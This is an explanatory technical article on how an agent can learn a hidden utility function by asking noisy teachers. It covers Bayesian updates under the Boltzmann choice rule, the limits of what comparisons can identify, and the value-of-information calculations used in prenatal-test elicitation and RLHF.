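# Learning a hidden utility function by asking teachers while acting

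## Acting on a utility function the agent cannot see

Learning a hidden utility function from teachers is a problem in decision theory and machine learning. An agent must choose among actions, and a utility function scores the outcomes, but the agent cannot observe the scores. It can only query people or instruments that give imperfect information about the function. Each question uses up money, somebody's patience, or a turn in which the agent could have acted.

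The function stays hidden mostly because people are bad at writing it down. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ask what reward function would suit a household robot or a car in busy traffic, and collect cases in which hand-written functions went wrong, such as agents that left a game early to avoid negative rewards. Asking people to state their utilities as numbers is not much better. Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000), in *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, report that different elicitation techniques give very different results for the same person, and that many people answer inconsistently even after training. So researchers tend to ask easier questions, usually which of two things is better, and infer the utilities from the answers.

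### Apples and bananas

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent has two levers, or "arms". The agent pulls the first arm, sees an apple and receives the apple's utility of 8 without seeing that number. It then pulls the second arm, sees a banana and receives a utility of 2, also hidden. After two turns it has earned 10 units of utility but does not know which fruit is better. On the third turn it asks an expert instead of pulling an arm, and the expert says that apples are better. The agent then pulls the first arm on every remaining turn.

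Whether the agent should give up a turn to ask the expert depends on how many turns are left. Suppose that each arm always yields the same fruit, that the expert never errs, and that the agent knows one fruit is worth 8 and the other 2 but not which. A blind pull is then worth 5 on average, and the agent learns nothing about the fruits' worth from pulling blindly. With N turns left, guessing yields 5N in expectation and asking first yields 8(N − 1). Asking first is therefore better only when at least three turns are left (16 against 15 with three turns, but 8 against 10 with two).

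The function that assigns 8 to apples and 2 to bananas is the *hidden utility function*, written U. When it scores the individual steps of a longer task, it is usually called a *reward function*. The expert is a *teacher*, meaning any person or instrument the agent can consult about U and whose answers contain some error. A laboratory test for an infection can be a teacher. The question the agent asks is a *query*.

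The agent cannot see U, so it uses a *belief*, a probability distribution over the utility functions that might be the true one. Before the query, the belief in the simplified fruit problem puts probability 1/2 on "apple 8, banana 2" and 1/2 on the reverse. Chajewska and colleagues similarly treat a patient's utility for each medical outcome as a random variable between 0 and 1, with a starting distribution that can come from databases of other people's utilities. Because expected utility is linear in the utilities of the outcomes, the agent can replace every unknown utility with its mean under the belief and choose the action with the highest expected utility. Both fruits have a mean utility of 5 before the query, so the agent has no reason to prefer either arm.

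### How a teacher chooses

Real teachers make mistakes, and they make more of them when the two items are close in value. The standard way to express this is the Boltzmann-rational choice rule. A teacher prefers item i to item j with probability

Pr(i ≻ j) = exp(βU(i)) / (exp(βU(i)) + exp(βU(j))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(i) − U(j)))).

The number β is the teacher's *rationality parameter*. At β = 0 the teacher picks either item with equal probability, regardless of their values, and at very large β the teacher almost always picks the better one. If β = 0.5, the gap of 6 between apple and banana makes the exponent −3, so the teacher picks the apple with probability 1/(1 + e⁻³), or about 0.95. The same teacher picks the apple over a pear worth 7 only 62% of the time.

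A teacher with β = 0.1 gets even the apple and the banana right only about 65% of the time. In the turn-counting problem above, asking this teacher one question is worthwhile only if at least seven turns remain, compared with at least three for the expert who never errs.

The formula contains only the difference U(i) − U(j), so adding 100 to every utility would not change the teacher's answers. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) note in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that pairwise comparisons identify only differences in reward. From comparisons alone, the agent can learn that the teacher prefers apples to bananas, but not whether either fruit is good. Doubling every utility and halving β also gives the same probabilities, so an agent that knows neither the utilities nor β cannot distinguish a careful teacher with mild preferences from a careless one with strong preferences.

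When β is 1, the rule is the Bradley-Terry model, the name most writers on language models use. Freedman and colleagues call Boltzmann rationality the dominant model for safety fine-tuning language models, but concede that it does not capture every nuance of human decision-making.

### Bandits, Markov decision processes and POMDPs

A *multi-armed bandit* has K arms, each with a fixed probability distribution over utilities, unknown to the agent. At each step the agent pulls one arm and receives a utility drawn from that arm's distribution, aiming to maximize the expected total. In the standard version the agent sees the utility it receives, so it learns about the arms by pulling them. The fruit example differs only in that the agent does not see these utilities, so it needs a teacher.

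A *Markov decision process* (MDP) describes a world that the agent's actions can change. Kaufmann and colleagues list its parts: a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state, a reward function that scores each action in each state, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward that arrives h steps from now is multiplied by γʰ, so with γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The best policy has the highest expected discounted sum of rewards.

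A *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP) is an MDP in which the agent does not see the state. It adds a set of observations and an observation function, which gives the probability of each observation after an action. The agent keeps a belief over states and acts on it, and a good policy will sometimes take an action only to gain information. To model a hidden utility function U as part of a POMDP, one includes U in the state. Asking a question does not change U, and the answer is a noisy observation of it. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* (Boutilier, 2002) takes this approach to preference elicitation, which is asking a person questions in order to decide on that person's behalf.

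### Three tasks that look alike

Researchers who study hidden utilities pursue different goals, and a method that suits one goal can do badly at another.

Some researchers want to learn the utility function for its own sake. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, by Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, studies which teacher to ask to learn the reward function more accurately. The agent pulls no arms, incurs no penalty for querying, and is judged by how far its belief is from the truth. In the fruit example, such an agent would need to learn that the gap is 6, not just that apples are better, and it would ask about cherries even if no arm ever yields one.

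Others want to learn only enough about the utility function to make one good decision, which usually takes far less information than learning all of it. Boutilier points out that the utility of an impossible outcome has no bearing on the decision, and that even relevant information can be ignored if the burden of obtaining it outweighs the improvement in the decision. Chajewska and colleagues studied prenatal testing, where a patient chooses one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities, both of which carry a risk of miscarriage, or no test. Even after removing outcomes that are impossible, extremely unlikely or absent from medical practice, more than 70 remain, which is too many to ask a patient about. Their program therefore stops asking once the expected loss from its recommendation, compared with the best strategy for that patient, falls below a set threshold. *Preference Elicitation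 and Query Learning* takes a similar view of auctions, where the aim of questioning bidders is to find a good division of the goods, and their full preferences matter only so far as they help with that.

The agent with the apples and bananas has a third task, to earn utility while it learns. Every turn counts towards its total, including turns spent asking questions. With two turns left, it should guess rather than ask, as the arithmetic above showed. An agent that had to commit to one arm and lost no utility by asking questions should ask even with two turns left.

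Bandit theory formalizes the conflict between gaining utility while learning and choosing well at the end. *Cumulative regret* is the total utility an agent loses by not pulling the best arm each time. *Simple regret* is the loss from the single arm it recommends after its last pull. Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, proved that the smaller the cumulative regret, the larger the lower bound on the simple regret. Intuitively, an agent that keeps its cumulative regret low rarely pulls the arms that look worse, so it gathers little evidence that could correct a mistaken ranking.

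*Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) states the bound as r ≥ exp(−CR), where r is the simple regret, R the cumulative regret and C a positive constant. If R grows logarithmically in the number of pulls n, then r can shrink no faster than polynomially in n. Successive Rejects, which explores without regard to the reward it collects along the way, achieves a simple regret that shrinks exponentially in n. These results concern bandits with visible utilities. The conflict between keeping cumulative regret low and keeping simple regret low is probably at least as sharp when utilities are hidden, since a turn used to ask a question yields no reward.

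*Active Learning for Stochastic Contextual Linear Bandits* (2026) makes a similar point with a thought experiment about contextual bandits, where the agent sees some information about the situation before it acts. If the agent chooses its own contexts and is scored on cumulative regret, it can pick one context, learn a good action there and keep choosing that context forever. Its regret will be low, but it will have learned almost nothing about how to act in other contexts.

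### Collecting comparisons first and training afterwards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to fit language models to human preferences, usually separates learning from acting. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the basic recipe: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect human preferences and train a *reward model* on them, then optimise the language model against the reward model's scores. The reward model is usually a neural network fitted to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under the Bradley-Terry rule. Freedman and colleagues, citing surveys from 2023 and 2024, report that most deployed systems use a fixed batch of comparisons. Developers therefore decide in advance how many questions to ask, and the system cannot ask another if it becomes uncertain while acting. The usual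 reward model also treats all the answers as coming from one teacher with one β, so it gives no basis for choosing whom to ask. Developers do choose their annotators, but *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) finds that technical reports often justify these choices only partially or not at all.

Some methods do not rely on a fixed batch. The generic algorithm in Kaufmann and colleagues' survey alternates between querying and training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) recounts that the system in the original 2017 formulation kept several reward models and asked people about the comparisons on which the models disagreed most. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats *online* RLHF, in which developers collect further comparisons adaptively, as a separate paradigm from *offline* RLHF. *ActiveUltraFeedback*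 (2026) presents a pipeline that can select pairs of responses with methods for dueling bandits, which are bandit problems where the feedback shows only which of two chosen actions is better.

It is unclear how much careful selection helps. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compares an active method with random choice at equal budgets, and raises the question of when selection helps if a strong language model already supplies good candidates. Picking an informative pair is a separate problem from deciding whether to stop acting and ask, or whom to ask.

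Designing such an agent requires a rule for how an answer from a teacher of a given reliability should change the agent's belief about U, and a formal model that fits the problem. A bandit may be enough if actions don't affect the next situation, while a POMDP can also represent actions that change the world and questions whose benefits come only several steps later. The fruit example has features of both, since its arms are those of a bandit and its hidden utility function is the unchanging state of a POMDP.

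## How a teacher's answer changes the agent's belief

Suppose an agent asks a teacher whether item A is better than item B, and the teacher answers "A". Some of the utility functions the agent considers possible made that answer likely and others made it unlikely. The agent should shift probability towards the functions that made it likely, and Bayes' rule gives the size of the shift:

P(U | "A") = P("A" | U) P(U) / P("A").

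P(U) is the *prior*, the belief before the answer, and P(U | "A") is the *posterior*, the belief after it. P("A" | U) is the *likelihood*, the probability that the teacher would answer "A" if U were the true utility function. For a Boltzmann-rational teacher, the likelihood comes from the choice rule given earlier. The denominator P("A") is the average of the likelihoods, weighted by the prior, and dividing by it makes the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

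### A worked example

Let the gap U(A) − U(B) be +2, +0.5 or −1, each with probability 1/3, and let the teacher have β = 1. If the gap is +2, the teacher answers "A" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 0.881. If it is +0.5, the probability is 0.622. If it is −1, "A" is a mistake, which the teacher makes with probability 0.269. When the teacher answers "A", the agent divides each likelihood by their sum, 1.772, because all three gaps have the same prior. The posterior probabilities are about 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15, and the agent's mean estimate of the gap rises from 0.5 to about 1.02.

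The agent then uses this posterior as its prior for the next question. The table shows the result of asking the teacher the same question again.

| Gap U(A) − U(B) | Prior | Likelihood of "A" | After "A" | After "A" and "A" | After "A" and "B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.333 | 0.881 | 0.497 | 0.628 | 0.196 |
| +0.5 | 0.333 | 0.622 | 0.351 | 0.314 | 0.438 |
| −1 | 0.333 | 0.269 | 0.152 | 0.059 | 0.366 |

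A second "A" makes the large gap even more probable. If the teacher answers "B" instead, +0.5 becomes the most probable gap, because a teacher is most likely to give both answers when the items are close in value. The order of the answers makes no difference, since the agent multiplies the same likelihoods either way. The calculation assumes that errors in the two answers are independent. A teacher who remembers the first answer and repeats it gives the agent less evidence than the table indicates.

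A teacher who never erred would always answer "A" whether the utility gap was +2 or +0.5, so the agent could never tell these gaps apart. This is why a noisy teacher can sometimes be the better choice.

An answer about one pair of items can also change the agent's beliefs about items that the teacher has not compared. Barnett and colleagues describe each item by a list of numbers, its *features*, and write its utility as a weighted sum of them. The agent keeps a belief over the weights, w. In their example the items are restaurants, with features for cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness. Suppose a user prefers a clean restaurant with mild food to a dirty one with spicy food. The agent should favour weights that reward cleanliness or penalise spice, though it cannot tell which of the two mattered. Its utility estimates for every other restaurant change as well.

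Correlations in the prior have a similar effect. Chajewska and colleagues think a woman's utilities for different outcomes involving a baby with Down's syndrome are probably correlated, so an answer about one such outcome should also change the estimates for the others.

### What the agent can expect before it asks

Before asking, the agent can calculate the belief each answer would produce. In the example, it assigns probability 0.591 to hearing "A" and 0.409 to hearing "B". An answer of "B" would leave probabilities of 0.097, 0.308 and 0.595 on the three gaps. The expected posterior probability of +2 is therefore 0.591 × 0.497 + 0.409 × 0.097 = 0.333, which equals its prior probability. The expected posterior probabilities of the other two gaps are also 1/3.

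This holds for any query. By Bayes' rule, P(a) P(U | a) = P(a | U) P(U) for each answer a. Summing over the answers gives

Σₐ P(a) P(U | a) = P(U) Σₐ P(a | U) = P(U),

because the probabilities of the possible answers sum to 1 under every utility function. So an agent with a correct model of the teacher cannot pick a question that it expects to make +2 more probable. If it could foresee such a rise, it should already have raised the probability.

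The average here uses the agent's own predictions of the answers. An onlooker who knew the gap was +2 would expect the teacher to say "A" 88% of the time and the agent's probability for +2 to rise from 0.33 to 0.45. Likewise, if the agent has the wrong β, someone who knows the right β may be able to predict which way the agent's belief will drift.

The agent can still expect to become less uncertain. A common measure of uncertainty is *entropy*, which is 0 bits when the agent is sure and 1.58 bits when it has three equally probable candidates. Hearing "A" lowers it to 1.44 bits and hearing "B" to 1.30, so the agent expects 1.38 bits after asking. The expected entropy after a query is never higher than the entropy before it, but a particular answer can raise entropy. If the teacher says "A" and then "B", entropy rises from 1.44 bits after the first answer to 1.51 after the second. In *Batch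 Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences*, Biyik, Anari and Sadigh (2024) choose queries by looking for the pair of robot movements with the largest expected fall in entropy.

If the prior and the choice model are right, the posterior should also be *calibrated*, meaning that the agent's 90% intervals should contain the true value about 90% of the time. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, tested this for a method that uses a user's choices between pairs of texts or captions to infer how much the user cares about each of several qualities. They drew simulated users from their own prior and choice model. The 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2% after 25. This is good evidence that their computation works, but not that real users follow the model, because the simulated users were generated from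 it.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Because of the form of the choice rule, the agent cannot use comparisons to identify a constant added to every utility or to separate β from the scale of the utilities, however many questions it asks. If the prior gives equal probability to "apple 8, banana 2" and "apple 108, banana 102", the posterior will too.

The constant does not affect which fruit the agent should prefer, but it can greatly affect whether the agent should use a turn to ask. In the fruit problem with an expert who never errs, asking was worthwhile with at least three turns left. Now suppose the fruits are worth 108 and 102. With N turns left, guessing yields 105N in expectation and asking first yields 108(N − 1), so asking is worthwhile only with at least 37 turns left. The expert gives the same answers in both problems, so an agent that learns only from comparisons between fruits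 cannot work out how many turns must remain for asking to be worthwhile. It also needs information about the constant, such as a comparison between a fruit and a turn in which it receives nothing.

Statisticians usually fix the constant by convention. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two common choices: make the utilities sum to zero, or set one chosen item's utility to zero. With n items, the agent then has n − 1 numbers to learn. Such a convention makes the estimates unique but gives the agent no information about the true level of the utilities.

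Freedman and colleagues assume instead that the agent knows the lowest and highest possible utilities. Their simplest method turns the choice rule around. If a teacher prefers i to j in a fraction P of many comparisons, the gap is

U(i) − U(j) = (1/β) ln(P / (1 − P)).

They then assign the lowest possible utility to the worst item and measure the others relative to it. This gets the level right only if that item's true utility is the lowest possible.

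The comparisons also have to link the items. If teachers compare apples with bananas and carrots with leeks, but never a fruit with a vegetable, one could add 5 to the utilities of both fruits and 50 to those of both vegetables without changing any answer. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), the best-fitting Bradley-Terry utilities are unique up to a single constant when the comparison graph is strongly connected, which means that a chain of recorded wins must lead from every item to every other. An agent with a prior needs only some chain of comparisons between the items, because the prior keeps its estimates finite even when one item has won every comparison.

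An agent that does not know β can still compare teachers. If one teacher prefers the apple to the banana 95.3% of the time and another does so 64.6% of the time, their log-odds are 3 and 0.6, so the first teacher's β is five times the second's, regardless of how much the fruits differ in utility. Freedman and colleagues prove that this works as long as the teachers answer about the same pair. They tested the procedure on simulated teachers with β of 0.01 and 1, scaling the larger estimate to 1. Over 100 simulations, the mean squared error was 0.061, which they call accurate. The typical error is therefore about 0.25, which is small enough to tell these two teachers apart but much too large to recover a β of 0.01.

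Another approach is to restrict the scale of the utilities and learn β along with them. Shen and colleagues require the weights to be non-negative and sum to 1, and infer a temperature that corresponds to 1/β. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis (2011), in *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning*, infer rewards by watching an agent act, without asking it anything. They put a prior on their equivalent of β and sample it jointly with the reward function. Biyik and colleagues limit the length of the weight vector to at most 1, since multiplying all the weights by a positive number leaves the true ranking unchanged. Their choice rule has no separate β. The vector's length takes its place, and a very short vector describes a person who answers almost at random.

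All of these methods rely on β staying the same from one question to the next. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) examines a teacher whose attention, and therefore β, varies between pairs, and who may also lean towards one item by default. If both can vary freely, any utility function can fit any set of answer frequencies, given suitable defaults. The problem remains even without defaults. A teacher who picks A 88% of the time might have β = 1 and a utility gap of 2, or β = 10 and a gap of 0.2. More comparisons of the same kind cannot separate these explanations, and a prior can only favour one of them in advance.

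### When the belief converges on the truth

Barnett and colleagues state a theorem that if the agent asks random questions of Boltzmann-rational teachers with positive, finite β, its posterior converges to the true weights, w\*, as the number of queries goes to infinity.

Their proof compares w\* with a rival, w. Each answer a multiplies the rival's posterior odds against the truth by P(a | w)/P(a | w\*). Taking negative logarithms turns this product into a sum, and the rival's probability goes to zero if the sum grows without limit. On average, each answer adds

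D = Σₐ P(a | w\*) ln [P(a | w\*) / P(a | w)].

This is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the true answer probabilities and those the rival predicts. It is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same and positive otherwise. If every query adds a positive amount on average, the sum diverges and the agent's probability for the rival goes to zero.

In the example with three gaps, if the true gap is +2, the agent learns which item is better long before it learns by how much. Each answer adds an average of 0.829 to the natural log odds against the rival gap of −1, but only 0.168 to those against the rival gap of +0.5. Five answers typically multiply the odds against −1 by about 63, while 20 answers multiply the odds against +0.5 by about 29.

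One step in the proof is wrong. Barnett and colleagues conclude that D is positive for every query when β is positive and finite, but D is zero whenever w and w\* give the same gap for the queried pair. If D is zero for only some queries, the agent can still use others to rule out the rival, but it can't if D is zero for every query it could ask.

The paper itself includes a case where the theorem as stated is false. For items without natural features, it suggests *one-hot* features, where each item is represented by a list with a 1 in its own position and 0 everywhere else. Each weight is then the utility of one item, and adding 5 to every weight leaves the differences in utility between items unchanged. "Apple 8, banana 2" and "apple 13, banana 7" therefore always give the same answer probabilities, so the teacher's answers never change their relative probability from its value in the prior.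 The most the agent can learn is the family of utility functions that differ from the true one by a constant.

Let φ be the difference between the features of the two items in a query. The theorem requires these differences to span the whole space of weights, because a rival w cannot be ruled out if (w − w\*)·φ = 0 for every query the agent asks. For random queries, this means that the average of the matrix φφᵀ is positive definite. Shen and colleagues also note that the answers in their method carry no direct information about directions outside the span of the comparisons, so the number of comparisons alone does not determine how uncertain the agent remains.

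One-hot differences contain one 1 and one −1, so their entries sum to zero and they cannot span the space. Fixing one item's utility at a known value solves this, provided the comparisons link all the items.

The mistake does not undermine the restaurant experiment in the same paper. Barnett and colleagues drew cleanliness, spiciness and vegan options at random, so the differences between restaurants spanned all three dimensions. If every restaurant had offered vegan options, the agent could never have learned the weight on them.

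The theorem also requires the prior to give the true weights positive probability and the agent to use the right choice rule and β. If the choice model is wrong, the belief can still become very concentrated. Under the conditions Shen and colleagues set out, it settles on the parameters that best predict the teacher's answers, which may not be the ones that describe what the teacher wants.

### Storing the belief

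With three candidate gaps, the agent stores only three probabilities. It can use the same method for any *grid* of candidate utility functions, multiplying each probability by the likelihood of the answer and then rescaling. The update is exact, but the grid quickly becomes too large as features are added. With 21 possible values for each weight, three features require 9,261 probabilities and ten require about 17 trillion. A grid also cannot represent a true function that lies between its points. Barnett and colleagues used a grid for their three restaurant weights. Freedman and colleagues also discretize utilities and arm distributions, and acknowledge that this makes larger problems difficult.

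Chajewska and colleagues avoid the grid by using a continuous distribution, either a Gaussian or a mixture of Gaussians, cut off so that utilities stay between 0 and 1. They ask *standard gamble* questions, in which the person chooses between outcome s for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability l and the worst with probability 1 − l. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst 0, so a person who prefers s has a utility of at least l for it. Because these two values are fixed, the answers can reveal the level and scale of the utilities, which ordinary comparisons leave open.

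Chajewska and colleagues assume the answers are free of error. Each answer rules out part of the distribution and leaves a truncated Gaussian, which they replace with a new, complete Gaussian when choosing the next question. This simplifies computation but puts a little probability back on values that the answer had ruled out. They use the correct distribution to decide when to stop. In their experiments, they had to ignore correlations between outcomes because their database of 51 utility functions was too small to estimate them reliably.

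Boutilier allows for mistaken answers, so the density stays above zero on both sides of the cut. If people answer wrongly 3% of the time, an answer in favour of s multiplies the density above l by 0.97 and the density below it by 0.03, before rescaling. (The paper's formula mistakenly reverses these two factors.) One Gaussian becomes a mixture of two truncated Gaussians, and the next answer can split both. After t answers there may be 2ᵗ pieces, so 20 questions about 20 different outcomes would produce more than a million.

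Boutilier suggests deleting pieces with little weight, or periodically fitting a smaller mixture to the whole belief. Deletion is faster, but if the true utility function lies in a deleted piece, that region has probability zero, and no later answer can raise that probability. Refitting is more accurate, but the system has to do it while the person waits. In his experiments, Boutilier used mixtures of uniform distributions, which split in the same way but are easier to update.

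*Particles* work for almost any choice rule. The agent draws a few thousand utility functions from the prior and, after each answer, multiplies each function's weight by the likelihood of that answer under it. Freedman and colleagues use a planning algorithm with such a weighted particle filter. But most particles soon have almost no weight. If the answers point to a region that held a thousandth of the prior probability, only about one particle in a thousand will be there. Copying the particles that still have weight adds no new candidates, and because the utility function never changes, the copies stay identical unless the algorithm changes them.

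The agent can instead draw a fresh sample from the posterior after each answer. Biyik and colleagues do this with a Metropolis algorithm, which moves through the space of weights and spends more time where the posterior is high. To speed it up, they replace the likelihood with a simpler function, min(1, e^gap) for the answer "A". In the worked example, this function gives +2 and +0.5 the same likelihood of 1, so the posterior after "A" is 0.42, 0.42 and 0.16 instead of 0.50, 0.35 and 0.15. The agent still learns that A is probably better, but the answer no longer counts as evidence that the gap is large. Even with this shortcut, Biyik and colleagues say that sampling and choosing a new query after every answer might be too slow for a person waiting to reply, which is one reason they send queries in batches.

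None of these methods carries over easily to a reward model that is a neural network with millions of weights. A *Laplace approximation* finds the best-fitting weights and centers a Gaussian on them, with its width set by the curvature of the posterior at that point. It describes only one peak, so it can miss a very different reward function that fits the answers equally well. An *ensemble* is a set of separately trained networks, and the agent treats disagreement between their predictions as uncertainty. Five networks are a very coarse sample of the possible reward functions, and similar training may lead them to the same prediction even where the teacher's answers don't determine the reward. Freedman and colleagues suggest both methods for extending their work to neural reward models but test neither.

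## What a question is worth before it is asked

If an agent can work out what it would believe after each possible answer to a query, it can also work out what it would then do. The *expected value of information* (EVOI) of a query is how much the agent expects the answer to improve its decision.

Vendrov, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Optimization for Bayesian Preference Elicitation*, define it in two steps. Let EU\*(P) be the expected utility of the best decision under a belief P, and let Pᵣ be the belief after answer r. The *posterior expected utility* of a query q averages over the answers:

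PEU(q) = Σᵣ P(r | q) EU\*(Pᵣ).

EVOI is the difference between this and what the agent could expect without asking:

EVOI(q) = PEU(q) − EU\*(P).

In the earlier example, the gap between items A and B is +2, +0.5 or −1 with equal probability, and the teacher has β = 1. Suppose the agent must now choose one of the two items, and count B's utility as 0. Without asking, the agent chooses A and expects 0.5. If it asks, the teacher answers "A" with probability 0.591, which raises the mean gap to 1.02, so the agent still chooses A. The answer "B" lowers the mean gap to −0.25, so the agent switches to B and gets 0. The posterior expected utility is 0.591 × 1.02 + 0.409 × 0, or about 0.60, and the EVOI is about 0.10. The question has value only because the teacher might answer "B" and change the agent's choice.

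EVOI is never negative. The agent could ignore the answer and keep its old decision, which would earn EU\*(P) on average, and choosing the best decision after each answer does at least as well. EVOI is zero when the same decision remains best after every possible answer, even if the answers change the belief a lot. Because EVOI is in units of utility, the agent can compare it directly with the utility it gives up by asking.

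### An interview about prenatal tests

Chajewska and colleagues used this idea in the program that advises patients on prenatal testing. The program repeats four steps:

1. Find the best strategy under the current belief. A strategy says which test to have, if any, and what to do after each result.
2. Estimate the expected loss from recommending that strategy now. If the loss is below a threshold, recommend it and stop.
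3. Otherwise, find the question with the highest EVOI and ask it.
4. Update the belief and return to the first step.

The questions are the standard gambles introduced earlier, in which l is the probability that the lottery gives the best outcome. A conventional interviewer varies l for one outcome until the patient is indifferent. The program doesn't need an exact utility, so it can move to a different outcome after every answer.

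Since l can be any number between 0 and 1, there are infinitely many questions about each outcome. Chajewska and colleagues prove that the program can ignore nearly all of them, because the best value of l is always one at which two strategies tie. Suppose one strategy is worth 0.6 for certain and another leads to an outcome whose utility u is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Without asking, the program recommends the first strategy, since u has a mean of only 0.5. If it learns that u is above l, the mean rises to (1 + l)/2. For l of at least 0.2, the posterior expected utility is therefore

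0.6l + (1 − l)(1 + l)/2,

which is highest at l = 0.6, exactly where the strategies tie. The EVOI there is 0.08. Asking whether u is above 0.5 is worth 0.075, and asking whether it is above 0.2 is worth nothing.

The general proof uses the fact that each strategy's expected utility is a straight line when plotted against u. Suppose the program would follow one strategy for answers below l and another for answers above it, and the two lines cross at a value higher than l. For every u between l and the crossing, the program would follow the worse strategy. Moving l up to the crossing fixes this. The number of values to check grows in proportion to the number of strategies that are best for some u, and there cannot be more of these strategies than nodes in the decision tree.

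To decide when to stop asking questions, the program draws utility functions from its belief, finds the best strategy for each, and averages how much worse the current recommendation does than that strategy. This average, the expected loss, equals the EVOI of an imaginary question that would reveal the whole utility function. No series of real questions can be worth more, so a small expected loss is a sound reason to stop.

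Chajewska and colleagues tested the program on the utility functions of 51 pregnant women who were considering prenatal diagnosis. They estimated the prior from four-fifths of the women, tested on the remaining fifth, and rotated the groups. They ran the test separately for each maternal age, using a model with 108 outcomes. With the looser of two stopping thresholds, interviews averaged 2.3 to 3.9 questions, depending on age, and the average utility loss was between 0.01 and 0.04. With the tighter threshold, interviews averaged 5.9 to 9.0 questions and the loss fell to between 0.001 and 0.015. The longest interview took 16 questions.

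Some individual recommendations were much worse than these averages. The largest loss was 0.28 with the looser threshold and 0.087 with the tighter one, on a scale where the best and worst outcomes are 1 apart. The program usually overestimated its loss, so it tended to ask too many questions. Its questions were also fairly easy. Over 20 questions, l was on average 0.21 away from the value at which the woman would have been indifferent, and people answer most reliably far from that point. But the answers came from stored utility functions, so the experiment measured how few error-free answers the program needs. It did not test how the program would cope with a patient who contradicts herself.

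### When one answer is not enough

These calculations use *myopic* EVOI, which values a question as if no other could follow. Chajewska and colleagues accept this because computing the full value, which accounts for every possible continuation of the interview, is intractable. Boutilier objects that if no single answer can change the decision, every question has a myopic value of zero, even when two or three answers together would change it.

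Suppose a program can recommend one of two flats to a client. The first is certainly worth 0.6 to the client. The second is worth 1 if the client minds neither stairs nor street noise, and 0 otherwise. The client has a 1/2 chance of minding each, independently, and answers questions without error. The second flat has an expected utility of 0.25, so the program would recommend the first. If the client does not mind stairs, the second flat's expected utility rises to 0.5, which is still below 0.6, and if the client does mind them, it falls to 0. Neither answer changes the recommendation, so the question about stairs has an EVOI of zero, and by symmetry so does the question about noise.

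Suppose the program asks about stairs first, and about noise only if the client does not mind stairs. With probability 1/4 both conditions hold and the client gets a flat with utility 1. Otherwise the client gets 0.6. The expected utility is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.7, a gain of 0.1. Half the time the program stops after one question, so it asks 1.5 on average. The plan is worthwhile if each question reduces utility by less than about 0.067. After a favourable answer about stairs, the myopic value of the question about noise is 0.2, but a myopic program never asks about stairs.

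The expected loss in this example is 0.1, so under the stopping rule of Chajewska and colleagues, their program would keep asking questions if the threshold were below 0.1. It would have no basis for choosing a question, though, because an irrelevant one, such as the colour of the front door, would also score zero.

Boutilier's example has seven outcomes. The user values two neighbouring outcomes in a ring of six at 0.9 or more and the other four at 0.1 or less, and each of the six possible pairs is equally probable. The program can make seven decisions. Six are gambles, one for each pair, with a 50% chance of either outcome in the pair. The seventh always gives a safe outcome worth about 0.75. If the program learns without error that the user values the sixth outcome highly, two pairs remain possible and the best gamble is worth about 0.725, so the program would still choose the safe outcome.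 One more well-chosen question identifies the pair and raises the expected utility to about 0.95. The myopic program asks nothing and recommends the safe outcome, while Boutilier's method, which plans a sequence of questions as a POMDP, asks until it finds the pair.

Looking two questions ahead solves both examples, but two is not always enough. *Depth or Description?* (2026) proves a general result about gathering observations to predict a label. If no set of fewer than k observations changes the label's probabilities, then every plan with fewer than k observations is worth exactly as much as stopping. If some fixed set of k observations beats stopping, planning k steps ahead is always enough to find a gain. For example, if the second flat suited only clients who minded both stairs and noise, or neither, one answer would leave the probability that it suits the client at exactly 1/2. The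 theorem's condition is stricter than Boutilier's, since in the original version of the example the first answer changes the probability but not the recommendation.

How much a myopic rule loses in practice depends on the problem. *Non-Myopic Active Feature Acquisition via Pathwise Policy Gradients* (2026) explains that repeated myopic selection can be close to optimal when each observation contributes separately to the prediction, or when costs are nearly uniform. In *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026), a system asks a new user five questions when 15 criteria might matter, and the myopic rule loses little because the system's belief includes correlations between criteria. According to the paper, losses should be larger with fewer questions, a weaker model of the correlations, or a few criteria that matter far more than the rest.

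*Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses the language model GPT-5 to simulate games of Twenty Questions about animals. It finds that the best question for one step can differ from the best question over two to five steps, though the two agreed more often later in the game. These are estimates from a limited sample of questions, so they do not show what an optimal player would ask.

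### Finding the question with the highest value

Even the myopic calculation can be slow. With 1,682 films there are about 1.4 million pairs to compare, and the agent must find the best recommendation after each answer to each pair. On film ratings from the MovieLens service, an exhaustive search took Vendrov and colleagues more than a day. Their method took less than three seconds. It treats the films' attributes as continuous numbers, improves a pair by following the gradient of EVOI, and then replaces the result with real films.

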